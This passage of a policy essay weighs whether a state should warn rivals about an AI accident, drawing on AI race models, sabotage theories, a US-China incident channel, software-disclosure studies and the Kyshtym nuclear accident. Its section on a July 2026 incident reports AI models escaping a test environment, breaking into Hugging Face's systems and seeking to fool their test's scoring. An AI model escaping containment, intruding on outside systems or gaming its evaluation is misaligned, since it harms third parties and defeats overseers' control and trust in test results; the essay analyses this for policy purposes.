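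It's hard to say how often states come close to war through such mistakes. The usual example is Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that simulated nuclear war. The Soviet Union readied nuclear forces and dispersed them to the field, and many scholars believe that its leaders feared a real attack. Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, counts this among the myths of the period. Because historians still disagree about one of the best-known cases, any estimate of the probability, including the 30% above, is little more than a guess. The United States and the Soviet Union still thought the danger serious enough to agree in 1971 to notify each other of nuclear accidents.

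### Does a warned rival take more care?

A rival that learns how a model escaped can fix its own sandboxes. It may also learn how advanced the announcing state's model is, which could change how hard the rival races. Several researchers have modelled AI development as a contest in which teams can get ahead by taking fewer precautions, and their results are relevant to this second effect.

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ, and each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is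 worth 0 to everybody.

When two teams know each other's capabilities and one leads by Δ, the laggard can win only if its safety is lower than the leader's safety, s, by more than Δ. Winning is therefore worth at most s − Δ to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The laggard has no reason to challenge a leader whose safety is at most Δ/e. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader with a lead of 0.8 can keep its safety at 0.8 without giving the laggard a reason to challenge it. With a lead of 0.1, it can keep its safety only at 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster.

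The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. A higher μ means capability matters more and a team gains less by skimping on safety.

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
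| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Disaster is least likely when nobody knows any side's capability, including their own, but governments have at least a rough idea of their own. An accident report moves them from the fourth column, where each side knows only its own capability, towards the fifth, where both are known. That raises the risk when enmity is high and capability matters a lot, and lowers it when enmity is lower and capability matters less. The comparison is imperfect because a report reveals only one side's capability.

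Knowledge looks especially dangerous here because of two assumptions, that even the slightest lead guarantees winning the race and that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager relax both in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their model, better performance only makes a team more likely to win, and how much more likely depends on how *decisive* the race is.

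Whether a team cuts safety depends on how much the cut would improve its chance of winning. Suppose two evenly matched teams at full enmity each have a safety level of 0.8, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If one team could guarantee a win by cutting its safety to 0.7, its expected payoff would rise to 0.7, and it would do so. If the same cut would only raise its chance of winning from 50% to 52%, its expected payoff would fall to about 0.36, and it would keep its safety at 0.8.

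Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, except in highly decisive races, it is usually safer for both sides to know each other's capability than for each to know only its own. States that discover a wide gap compete less, while states that discover a narrow one cut corners, and in less decisive races the first effect outweighs the second. In their model, the race also becomes more dangerous the more the loser's precautions matter, which is relevant to the extra 2.5 in the worked example. Losers tend to be weaker teams that take more risks, and each side is tempted to rely on the other's care.

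A wide gap does not always reduce the danger, however. *Safety Not Guaranteed* analyses when a lagging state uses a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard waits until it has caught up. A capable laggard in a bitter rivalry may gamble on a risky system. The paper also warns of risk compensation, in which a state responds to a safer technology by using it sooner. A rival that repaired its sandboxes after a warning might then test riskier models in them. Experimental evidence from people also suggests that falling behind leads to unsafe development (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 2026).

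The race models assume that the teams already know how dangerous the technology is, but an accident gives them new information about the danger. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, offer a way to think about such news. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a fixed rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms can race, or they can *pace*, which broadly means holding the more advanced firm to the speed of safety research. Fudenberg and Koh write about companies but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

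Suppose that racing together would raise both sides' profits by 10% a year and that pacing would raise them by 5%. If racing also brings a constant risk of disaster, both sides do better by pacing once that risk exceeds 5% a year. A report that raised both governments' estimates of the risk from 3% to 8% would lead both to prefer pacing. Pacing may be stable only at a higher risk, because a side that races alone also pulls ahead of the other.

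In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes restraint harder. A firm that can hide a new system until it is deployed can build a larger lead before its competitor responds, so it is more tempted to speed up. An accident report on an unreleased system lets the competitor respond sooner. Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their level of safety only once, so they can't use what they learn to respond to each other over time. That is the main reason openness looks better in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and real governments do respond over time.

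Even a frightened rival may keep going if it doubts that the announcing state will slow down. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, is a *trust dilemma*. Each state prefers mutual restraint to racing, and races only if it expects the other to. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when the risk is high, firms want to stop if and only if their competitors do. If they cannot monitor each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each waiting for the other to stop first. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of an AI system if the alternative were falling behind.

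A warning is therefore much more likely to change how the rival tests its models than how fast it builds them. Fixing a sandbox takes little effort and doesn't require trust. The 2.5 in the example depends only on the rival changing how it tests.

### Showing strength

The capability that a report reveals might also discourage the rival from attacking. States face a similar trade-off with secret weapons. An opponent must know about a weapon to be deterred by it, but may find a defence after learning how it works. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal*, argue that states in a long peacetime competition sometimes gain by revealing such capabilities. They are more likely to do so if they have other capabilities that do the same job and if the opponent would struggle to counter the one revealed.

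The United States first hid and later revealed its ability to track Soviet submarines. In the 1960s it could follow Soviet missile submarines, but it kept this secret because it had few other ways to detect preparations for war and thought the Soviets could easily respond. A spy ring led by John Walker gave the secret to the Soviets, who built longer-range missiles and kept their submarines near home. The United States took years to recover. By the 1980s American officials were confident that the Soviets would have great trouble building quieter submarines, and admirals spoke openly to Congress about what the US Navy could do. Long recounts this history in International Security's podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021) and judges the later openness fairly effective.

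Long uses software flaws as the example of something an opponent can fix quickly, so revealing the flaw in the file-transfer program would destroy its value as a weapon. But a state whose model finds such flaws in under an hour can presumably find more, so it loses little by giving up one. The rival can't easily counter the ability to find the rest. Green and Long's argument therefore favours revealing that the model found the flaw unaided, which seemed the most sensitive fact in the opening section's table.

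The accident is also evidence that the capability exists. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, observe that an opponent is likely to dismiss an unsupported claim to a secret capability. A rival with corrupted records on its own computers would find the claim harder to dismiss. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, adds that a state can reveal what it can do while hiding the technical details, much as a shortened report does. Green and Long also suggest deceiving the opponent about how a capability works, as the United States apparently did with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. That would be a bad idea in an accident report, because neighbours who discovered a false detail would have reason to distrust the rest.

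An accident is nevertheless a poor way to deter anyone. A threat works if the state can carry it out when provoked and hold back otherwise, but the state has just shown that its model acts without orders. The threat also has to outweigh what the rival would gain. In the base case, the rival gains 4 and loses 1 by attacking a known weakness, so it would hold back only if it expected a further loss of more than 3 from retaliation. If the report also reveals the shared password, it gives the rival the reason to attack. Deterrence might be a small consolation to a state that has other reasons to announce, but it is probably not a reason by itself.

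### Could the report invite sabotage?

Hendrycks and colleagues give a reason to think that a display of strength would provoke a rival rather than deter it. They argue that any great power that sees another approaching dominance through AI will first spy on the project, then sabotage it covertly, then attack its data centres or their power supply with cyberattacks or even missiles. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already exists.

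A state might attack because it fears that its rival will build a powerful AI and control it, or that its rival will build one and lose control of it. Progress reports normally raise only the first fear. A report on an escaped model could raise both, because it shows that the model is capable and that the laboratory could not contain it.

Whether the report would count as evidence of a bid for dominance depends on its contents. Hendrycks and colleagues include an AI cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure among the weapons that could give a state dominance. A model that finds an unknown flaw in a widely used program within an hour is a step towards such a weapon, although corrupting records for nine hours is far less serious than destroying infrastructure. A report about a chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice would not count at all. The most alarming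 report would be about a model that was improving its own successors when it escaped, because Hendrycks and colleagues regard AI that automates AI research as a likely route both to dominance and to loss of control.

Even a slight increase in the chance of sabotage could reverse the decision. In the extended example, the full report leaves the state only 0.5 better off than silence. If sabotage would do 20 units of damage, the report stops being worthwhile once it raises the chance of sabotage by more than 2.5 percentage points. The shortened report gains 2.4, so it stays worthwhile for increases of up to 12 points.

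Researchers disagree widely about how likely such attacks are. *Demonstrating Restraint* places Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and notes that others think preventive attacks improbable. It also warns that a rival's perceptions may matter more than the facts. It cites a finding that Chinese military researchers saw AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, as a sign of American state power. A rival might likewise treat a private laboratory's accident as evidence of a government programme. Katzke and Futerman add that a rival might risk a limited attack, believing it could avoid a wider war.

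The risk of sabotage may also be a reason to warn the rival. Hendrycks and colleagues think that rumours alone can cause alarm, and that a state can reduce the risk of sabotage by letting rivals see what its projects are for. They suggest that AI inspectors could check a data centre and report only whether it was building a destabilising model. They also expect rivals to have little difficulty spying on AI companies. If the rival is likely to learn of the accident anyway, the state can at least explain what happened and what it has since changed.

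Openness about one accident will not settle a rival's larger fear of what the state would do with overwhelming power. *Demonstrating Restraint* describes a "power shift problem", in which a state's conduct today reveals little about how it would behave after gaining such power. A rival could therefore believe the whole accident report and still want to stop the project. The sabotage argument is strongest for reports that reveal a large and unexpected lead, so a state with such a lead has good reason to leave the size of it out of the warning.

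### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 20 September 2026, after talks in New York with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. ABC News, in *Bessent* (2026), also gives the account from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which mentioned only issues "relating to AI". By the next day, Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The talks did not cover American export controls on chips.

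President Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington. On 25 September the White House announced that the two countries had agreed to set up the channel and a wider dialogue on AI, with the next round due by November (Hürriyet Daily News, *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement.

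Bessent described the plan again in a speech on 10 November. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the two sides would share good practices for testing models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports the speech and also reports that President Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

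Bessent also said that Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where they were to meet alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit of 18–19 November. Before that meeting, officials had said little publicly about how the channel would work.

| Question | What officials had said publicly by mid-November |
|---|---|
| What triggers an alert? | A "serious" incident involving either country's models, with no stated threshold |
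| Who operates the channel? | Nothing |
| How soon must a state send an alert? | Promptly, with no stated deadline |
| What happens after an alert? | Nothing |
| Is the channel working? | Still in development |

The last answer comes from EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). The others draw on EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), published just before the Shenzhen meeting.

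Bessent's stated purpose fits the danger of mistaken attacks better than it fits the other arguments for warning a rival. For that purpose, the announcing state need only say that one of its models is loose, that nobody ordered it, and which program to switch off. It can leave out the password and the instructions that led the model to break out, and still warn its neighbours through separate private channels.

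The missing details determine what the rival can infer from silence. If "serious" has no definition, a government can decide that an embarrassing accident was minor and say nothing, much as the state in the base case can pass off a month with an accident as a quiet one. If the trigger were precise, such as any model reaching a computer outside its laboratory, the rival would see an intrusion without an alert as either a broken promise or an attack. That would put more pressure on governments to report, but it would also increase the danger from accidents that the laboratory fails to notice.

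How quickly a warning reaches the rival depends on who handles it. The Treasury led the American side of the talks, but the first people to know about an escaped model will be engineers at a private company. In the invented accident, those engineers would have to reach their own government, which would then have to judge the incident serious and contact its counterpart before the rival's investigators reached their own conclusion.

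## Can a warning protect neighbours without instructing the rival?

People who expect silence assume that a report will teach the rival nearly as much as it teaches the neighbours, while those who favour shortened or private reports assume that someone can inform the neighbours without teaching the rival as much. Software security offers the best evidence on who is right, because public notices about flawed programs reach both defenders and attackers, and researchers have counted the attacks that followed. The accident at OpenAI in July 2026 adds a case in which the flaw came to light because of an unreleased AI model.

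### Attacks before and after disclosure

The main counts are more than a decade old, from a time when people found flaws and wrote attacks without help from AI. This makes them a better guide to how attackers respond to a notice than to how fast they do so today.

In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used 14 *honeypots*, decoy computers that nobody uses for real work, so attacks on them are easy to recognise. They recorded the traffic in nine periods of up to a week between November 2002 and December 2003, and checked it for attacks on 328 flaws chosen at random from a public database. Attackers used only 44 of these flaws. At any given time, each flaw was secret, public without a repair, or public with one.

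The table gives the change in attacks per decoy per day, by three methods.

| Method | Publishing a secret flaw without a repair | Releasing a repair for a public flaw | Publishing a flaw and its repair together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing changes over time between groups of flaws | +0.74 | −0.48 | +0.25 |
| Regression that gives each flaw its own average | +0.11 | +0.17 | +0.28 |
| Regression that also allows for time since publication and repair | Sharp rise, then slow decline | Sharp fall, then slow rise | Rise, then slow decline |

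All three methods indicate that publishing a flaw brings more attacks, but they give different results on whether a later repair reduces them. Arora and colleagues conclude that it does, but their second method gives the opposite result, so the conclusion is fragile. Attackers may also learn from repairs. When a repair came out with the notice, the first attack followed after 16 days on average, compared with 40 days when there was no repair.

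A rise in the attacks that decoys record does not necessarily mean more harm, because an attempt fails against a computer whose owner has repaired it. In Arora and colleagues' model, the number of successful attacks is proportional to attempts multiplied by the share of vulnerable systems still unrepaired. If publication triples the attempts, harm still falls once more than two thirds of owners have made the repair. Decoys also miss attacks aimed at a chosen organisation, which is how a rival state would probably attack.

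Attackers can exploit a flaw while it is still secret. Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş searched records of files downloaded on 11 million computers for malicious files that appeared before anyone had announced the flaws they exploited. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013) reports that they found 18 such flaws, and that nobody had previously known about the early attacks on 11 of them. The early attacks lasted 312 days on average, and some remained unknown for up to two and a half years. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times, according to the abstract of their 2012 paper, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Studying Zero-Day Attacks* (2012).

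If successes grew in proportion to attempts, 99.999% of owners would have to make the repair to offset a rise that large. The true harm must be much smaller, because a hundred attacks on one unrepaired computer do not do a hundred times the damage of one. Still, judging by the two figures, a notice seems to change who attacks. Before it, a few capable attackers exploit the flaw quietly, and afterwards almost anyone can. A state's main rival may well be one of the early attackers. In that case, the notice takes away the rival's means of attack and temporarily gives everyone else a less effective one.

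These extra attacks mostly hurt neighbours that are slow to make repairs, so in the worked example they reduce b, the benefit of warning, more than they raise C, the exploitation cost. They can still change the decision, because the shortened report described earlier leaves the state only 0.4 better off than silence. The state counts 30% of its neighbours' losses, so if the report set off attacks that wiped out more than about 1.3 of the 8 units it saved them, the state would stay silent.

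### Does telling some defenders first help?

*Acquisition and Diffusion of Technology Innovation* (Ransbotham, 2008) tested something close to a head start for defenders. In 2006 and 2007, two programmes, iDefense and the Zero Day Initiative, paid people who found software flaws and passed the information to defenders. Ransbotham compared these flaws with flaws that researchers had announced through unpaid channels, using 2.4 billion alerts from systems that detect intrusions on company networks. Attackers exploited 153 of the 1,252 flaws for which he had full data.

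Flaws from the paid programmes were as likely as others to be attacked eventually. They were less likely to be attacked in the first week after publication, although the difference was no longer clear after a month, and they produced fewer alerts overall. In a later version published in 2012, Ransbotham and two co-authors reported that the risk of attack was lower too.

A few quiet days help someone who only needs to switch off a program much more than someone who needs weeks to install a repair. Part of the effect may also come from the flaws themselves. The paid programmes handled only 345 of the 13,249 flaws announced in those two years, and Ransbotham could only partly adjust for how those 345 differed from the rest.

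Even content meant only to protect may help attackers. Security companies write *signatures*, patterns that let their software recognise an attack and block it. Ransbotham also found that flaws were more likely to come under attack if they had a signature when they became public. He takes this as some evidence that attackers study signatures to learn how a flaw works. But software that had the right signature from the start may simply have detected more of the attacks.

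Later research compared full disclosure with more limited forms. According to a Temple University seminar summary, full disclosure made attacks start sooner and reach more targets but did not change their total volume. If that holds generally, a state that leaves technical details out of its announcement gives its neighbours time but should not expect to prevent the attacks altogether.

### From repair to attack in 2026

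That time has become shorter. On 28 August 2026, the software company JFrog released a fix for a flaw in Artifactory, a program that stores and distributes software packages. The Stack reports that attackers were using the flaw by 1 September. The difference between the old and new versions pointed to the flaw, and a researcher had published a demonstration attack. On 2 September, the US government added the flaw to its list of those known to be under attack, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026).

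In another case from 2026, attackers began exploiting a flaw in Marimo, a programming tool, less than 10 hours after technical details became public. Fixed Intel's *Hackers exploit Marimo flaw to deploy NKAbuse malware from Hugging Face* attributes that figure to a cloud-security company.

These two cases made the news because attackers moved quickly, so they aren't directly comparable with the 16-day average from 2003. The dates don't prove that AI was responsible, but they are consistent with Landolt and colleagues' figure of hours from repair to attack.

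Defenders have not speeded up to match. If users install a repair at a steady rate over the nine weeks that Landolt and colleagues allow, this is how many are still exposed when the first attack arrives:

| First attack after | Share of users who have made the repair | Share still exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 days | 25% | 75% |
| 4 days | 6% | 94% |
| 10 hours | Less than 1% | More than 99% |

A warning that relies on a repair therefore protects few people before the first attack. An instruction to switch the program off can protect people the same day. It also gives an attacker less information, because it names the program but not the flaw. But a rival with a strong enough model could still find the flaw knowing only the program's name.

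### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

In July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Several organisations then published accounts over six weeks, and the order in which facts came out shows how a developer handled a warning that many people would read.

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the incident. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported that an AI agent had carried out the whole intrusion, but the company did not know which model it was or who had sent it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own models were responsible, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) published a statement accepting that they were.

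The statement left out many details. Fortune (2026) reported that executives at other AI companies pressed OpenAI for more, and that on 24 July it promised a technical report but gave no date. Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI added facts on 28 and 29 July, when Hugging Face's 23-page post-mortem also came out. OpenAI staff spoke at a security conference on 5 August, and the company published its full report on 26 August.

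| Date and source | Told defenders | Revealed about unreleased models | Revealed about OpenAI's security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July, Hugging Face | Change access tokens and check accounts for unusual activity | An unknown AI agent could carry out such an intrusion | Nothing, because nobody had identified OpenAI |
| 21 July, OpenAI | Models can find new flaws in real systems, even without seeing the source code | OpenAI had a model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol | Its test environment had failed, and it had turned off some safeguards for the test |
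| 28 July, OpenAI | The flawed program was Artifactory | The model was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and it had now been shut away | Its models had also used accounts on four other services during the incident |
| 26 August, OpenAI | Which conditions led the models to misbehave, and which safeguards OpenAI was adding | The prototype was about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, with training in persistence and teamwork | Staff had seen warning signs since May |

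For a week, OpenAI's public statement left out the fact most useful to many defenders, which was that the flawed program was JFrog's Artifactory. OpenAI had told JFrog about one flaw on 6 July, before the intrusion on Hugging Face, and reported the others as it found them. JFrog praised how OpenAI handled this. When JFrog released fixes in late July, its notes listed nine flaws without mentioning that anyone had exploited them, and it declined to give details, which gave defenders the usual head start over attackers.

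The facts about OpenAI's own failings took longest to emerge. On 21 July the company said its security team had discovered the unusual activity. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of the August report, disclosed that a team had noticed some of the behaviour in late May. The OpenAI technical report adds that responders looked into an alert on 27 June and advised that the test did not need to stop. The company did not learn that its models had broken into Hugging Face until about a week after it happened.

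It is hard to tell how much of this OpenAI held back and how much it had not yet worked out. The August report says that the leaders handling the July response had not understood the significance of the earlier signs. In July OpenAI also believed that its models had broken into Hugging Face to get answers to the test. Investigators later found that the models could already produce answers and had broken in mainly to learn how the scoring worked so they could fool it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). A state that hurries to warn its neighbours may likewise give them the wrong cause for an accident, though its advice about what to switch off could still be right.

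Forlini notes that even OpenAI's August report omitted the exact instructions the company had given its models and, unlike Hugging Face's post-mortem, contained no code. OpenAI did not explain the omission. The opening section's table lists such instructions among the facts that help both neighbours and the rival.

### Which facts came apart

Advice to users was easy to separate from information about the model. Hugging Face told its users to change their access tokens before it knew anything about the attacker, so the advice could not have revealed whose model was responsible or how capable it was.

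Neighbours also need the name of the program, and it gives a rival little information about the model that found the flaw. But publishing it shows attackers where to look, which puts Artifactory's users at risk.

Between 16 and 21 July, defenders knew that an AI agent could do this, but a competitor reading the same notice could not have known that OpenAI's models were responsible. Hugging Face had in effect issued an anonymous report, although only because it did not know the developer's name. The name was still useful to defenders, because once they had it they could stop looking for a criminal and ask OpenAI which other systems its models had reached.

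OpenAI could not publicly warn defenders that a model could do something new without also telling its rivals. It said it published early findings on 21 July to help defenders understand what had happened and to help people "calibrate on what models are now capable of". A hospital deciding how much to spend on security needs to know that AI models can carry out a long intrusion unaided, but a competitor deciding how hard to push its own research learns this from the same announcement, however it is worded.

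How much the competitor gains from a warning depends on what it already knew. The UK AI Security Institute had already published tests in which GPT-5.6 Sol and other models carried out long attacks on simulated networks. The accident confirmed that they could do this on real systems too, which was less surprising than a new ability would have been. OpenAI also expected many outside models, including open ones, to reach a similar level soon. If so, the news was already becoming less useful to competitors, and defenders had only a short time to act on it.

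In the August report, OpenAI gave competitors a more instructive clue by describing the prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and trained for persistence and teamwork between agents. Competitors could infer that a developer could get this behaviour without building a larger model. Other laboratories can use the same information to decide which of their own models need the strongest containment. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends leaving out training methods, which would have protected the developer but deprived everyone who tests similar models of some useful information.

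Test results raise the same difficulty. OpenAI reported that 198 of the 898 problems in the test had never been solved by any of its models, and that 93% of the problems the models discussed with each other came from those 198. Other developers can learn from this that a model with a lot of time and an apparently impossible task may start to cheat. But a competitor can also work out from the figures that OpenAI's models had between them solved the other 700.

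Facts about weak security became safer to publish as they went out of date. By late August OpenAI had taken Artifactory out of the environment where it tested its models and had started to rebuild the systems those models had compromised. An intruder who read about the missed alerts then would have learned about defences that OpenAI was already replacing. The same account would have helped an intruder much more on 22 July. But the delay also left other laboratories without the list of missed signs for five weeks, during which they were presumably running tests of their own.

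| Kind of fact | Can a developer give it to neighbours alone? |
|---|---|
| What users should do now | Yes, for practical purposes |
| Which program needs repair | Mostly, though attackers learn where to look |
| Whose model it was | Yes, until someone traces it |
| Where the developer's security failed | After the developer has fixed it |
| How the model was trained and tested | Only by telling some laboratories in private |
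| That a model can do something new | No |

OpenAI used a form of private disclosure for the most sensitive material, giving about 1,300 records of its models' reasoning and actions to three outside investigators, two from the evaluation group METR and one working for Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents their findings. The investigators resemble the trusted recipient that Carnegie and Carson propose for states.

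OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May and June and the company's slow discovery afterwards. Readers therefore got an independent account of what the models did, but had to rely on OpenAI for most of the account of what the company did. A state that invited inspectors could restrict them in the same way, so neighbours should ask who chose the period they could examine.

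### Who used the information

Defenders used the disclosures quickly. On 27 July, six days after OpenAI's first statement, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of security chiefs had reviewed, advised organisations that run AI agents. JFrog repaired its program. Nobody has measured how many attacks these steps prevented, but defenders could act on a report that left out most of the strategic content.

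Hugging Face's notice, OpenAI's July statement and Forlini's reporting do not name any competitor or foreign government that used the disclosures. This is only weak evidence that none did, because a laboratory that changed its training after reading about the prototype would have no reason to announce it, and a spy service that studied OpenAI's missed alerts would have good reason to keep that secret.

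Attacks on the flaws, by criminals or others, would be easier to see. In late July the security company Rescana knew of no use of the flaws outside OpenAI's tests, though it warned that publicity made copycat attacks more likely. The attacks that began on 1 September used a different flaw, which JFrog repaired a month after the ones OpenAI had reported. Techzine's *Software targeted in Hugging Face attack exploited again* notes that Artifactory was involved in the July incident, but does not identify the attackers as a rival laboratory or a state. The July publicity may have drawn the attackers' attention to Artifactory, or they may equally have been following new repairs for popular software, as attackers routinely do.

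### A company is not a state

OpenAI was not as free to choose as the announcing state in the worked example. Hugging Face had already published its notice and gone to the police, and it held technical evidence that included OpenAI's name. The disclosure is therefore poor evidence of what a laboratory or government would do if nobody else knew. Victims can also publish facts that the announcing party would prefer to omit. Hugging Face's post-mortem, to which OpenAI contributed, contained code and other evidence of what the models had done, and OpenAI could not have kept all of this from the public.

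OpenAI sells AI models, so its statement about an accident was also a statement about how capable its products are. The July text described "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and invited defenders to apply for access to the company's models. A government gains less from such advertising, apart from any deterrent effect, so a company may be more willing than a state to reveal what its models can do.

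But a company can lose customers. By 7 August the accident was costing OpenAI millions, according to the headline of *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI also paused part of its training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Neither setback depended on a competitor exploiting anything in the reports. They belong in the same category as the blame and compensation a state would face from its neighbours, and they are almost no help in estimating C.

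Companies and states probably differ most in how much harm a rival can do by exploiting a warning. Another American AI company that reads about weak monitoring at OpenAI can try to win its customers, but breaking into OpenAI's servers would be illegal. A rival state has intelligence services whose job is to break into servers. Publishing the same paragraph about a missed alert could therefore harm a government much more than it harmed OpenAI. A government can also classify the paragraph, along with any victim's account of the accident that it has the legal power to suppress.

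## Does silence keep the rival ignorant?

Classifying an accident report protects a state only if the rival cannot learn the same things another way. In the decision rule, the chance that the rival finds out anyway raises L, the state's expected loss from staying silent. In the base case, the state should announce once L reaches 2. L reaches 2 at a 40% chance of discovery if the rival could then do the full damage of 5, or at about 67% if it could do only 3.

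Nuclear programmes offer a good test because governments have hidden nuclear accidents from rivals with large intelligence services, and some of the records are now public. But historians can study only the accidents that became known, so rivals probably find out less often than these cases suggest.

### Kyshtym: a rival that knew and kept quiet

On 29 September 1957, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Soviet Union's first plutonium plant, near Kyshtym in the Urals. The tank's cooling system had failed and the waste had begun to dry out (Los Angeles Times, *Fiddling as Nuclear Disaster Brews*, 1989). The fallout settled over 20,000 square kilometres, where 270,000 people lived (Environment & Society Portal). The Soviet government evacuated about 10,000 people but did not admit the explosion until 1989 (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*, 1989).

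A prompt public report would have let people living under the cloud avoid local food and water. It would also have given engineers at Hanford, an American plutonium plant, a reason to check whether their own waste tanks could explode. But the United States would have learned something about Soviet plutonium production, such as how much waste the Soviet plant was storing.

News of an accident reached the CIA within eight months. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* includes several CIA reports based on what travellers and residents had seen or heard.

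| Date of CIA report | What informants said |
|---|---|
| May 1958 | People throughout the Soviet Union knew of an accidental atomic explosion in Chelyabinsk province that spring |
| March 1959 | After an accident in the winter of 1957, food shops in one town closed and new supplies came in by train and truck |
| August 1959 | An accident had contaminated the soil, and the authorities had resettled people |
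| February 1961 | An explosion in March 1958 had wrecked part of a nuclear plant at Kyshtym, and contaminated villages had burned down |

The informant in the 1961 report did not know whether the explosion was nuclear or chemical. Others dated an explosion to the spring of 1959 or April 1960, so a reader of the whole file might have counted several accidents.

The Environment & Society Portal says that informants and spy photographs had given the CIA a clear picture of the Kyshtym accident by 1960. That seems right about the accident's location, but not about its cause. An internal CIA memo, *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978), called it a reactor accident and dismissed an explosion of stored waste as "a scientifically incredible event". The US Department of Energy told a congressman the same year that it could not conceive of a credible accident of that kind.

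By then Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet geneticist, had publicly blamed buried waste. Brown's *The Kyshtym Explosion* describes how Soviet officials set up a research station on the contaminated land. Medvedev inferred the location of this research, and so of the contaminated land, from the plants and animals in articles published in ordinary Soviet journals. A study at Oak Ridge, an American government laboratory, repeated the exercise with more than 150 articles and also concluded that a vast contaminated area existed.

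In 1982, American government scientists still rejected Medvedev's explanation that a nuclear waste accident was to blame. Soran and Stillman (1982), in *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster*, assumed that the Soviet plant resembled Hanford and attributed most of the damage to years of radioactive cooling water and acid smoke. They accepted that dried waste in an open pond might have exploded, but did not think a waste accident was the main cause. Soviet records later showed that Medvedev had been much closer to the truth, according to Understanding Society's *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019).

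Soviet silence therefore failed to hide the plant but did hide the fact that stored waste could explode. That fact was more useful to Americans for protecting themselves than for harming the Soviet Union. In 1990 the GAO, the US Congress's auditor, found that 22 of Hanford's 149 older waste tanks held significant amounts of ferrocyanide, which can explode. In *Consequences of Explosion of Hanford's Single-Shell Tanks Are Understated* (1990), the GAO concluded that an explosion might be unlikely but that nobody knew enough about the tanks to rule one out. Operators measured the temperature along only one vertical line in tanks 75 feet across, so they could have missed a hot spot. Drying waste was a concern at both Hanford and Kyshtym, though the chemistry was not necessarily the same.

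The United States kept quiet too. NZPA's *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster* reported that the CIA gave a citizens' group 14 documents in November 1977 and withheld 15. The CIA's covering letter mainly cited classification and the need to protect intelligence sources and methods. The 1978 memo gave a different reason for not publishing an account of the accident: the CIA might get caught in the middle of the American debate over nuclear power and waste. This supports the Environment & Society Portal's view that officials wanted to protect the nuclear industry and avoid questions about Hanford. But the memo was written two decades after the first reports, and a wish to protect informants could explain the earlier silence equally well.

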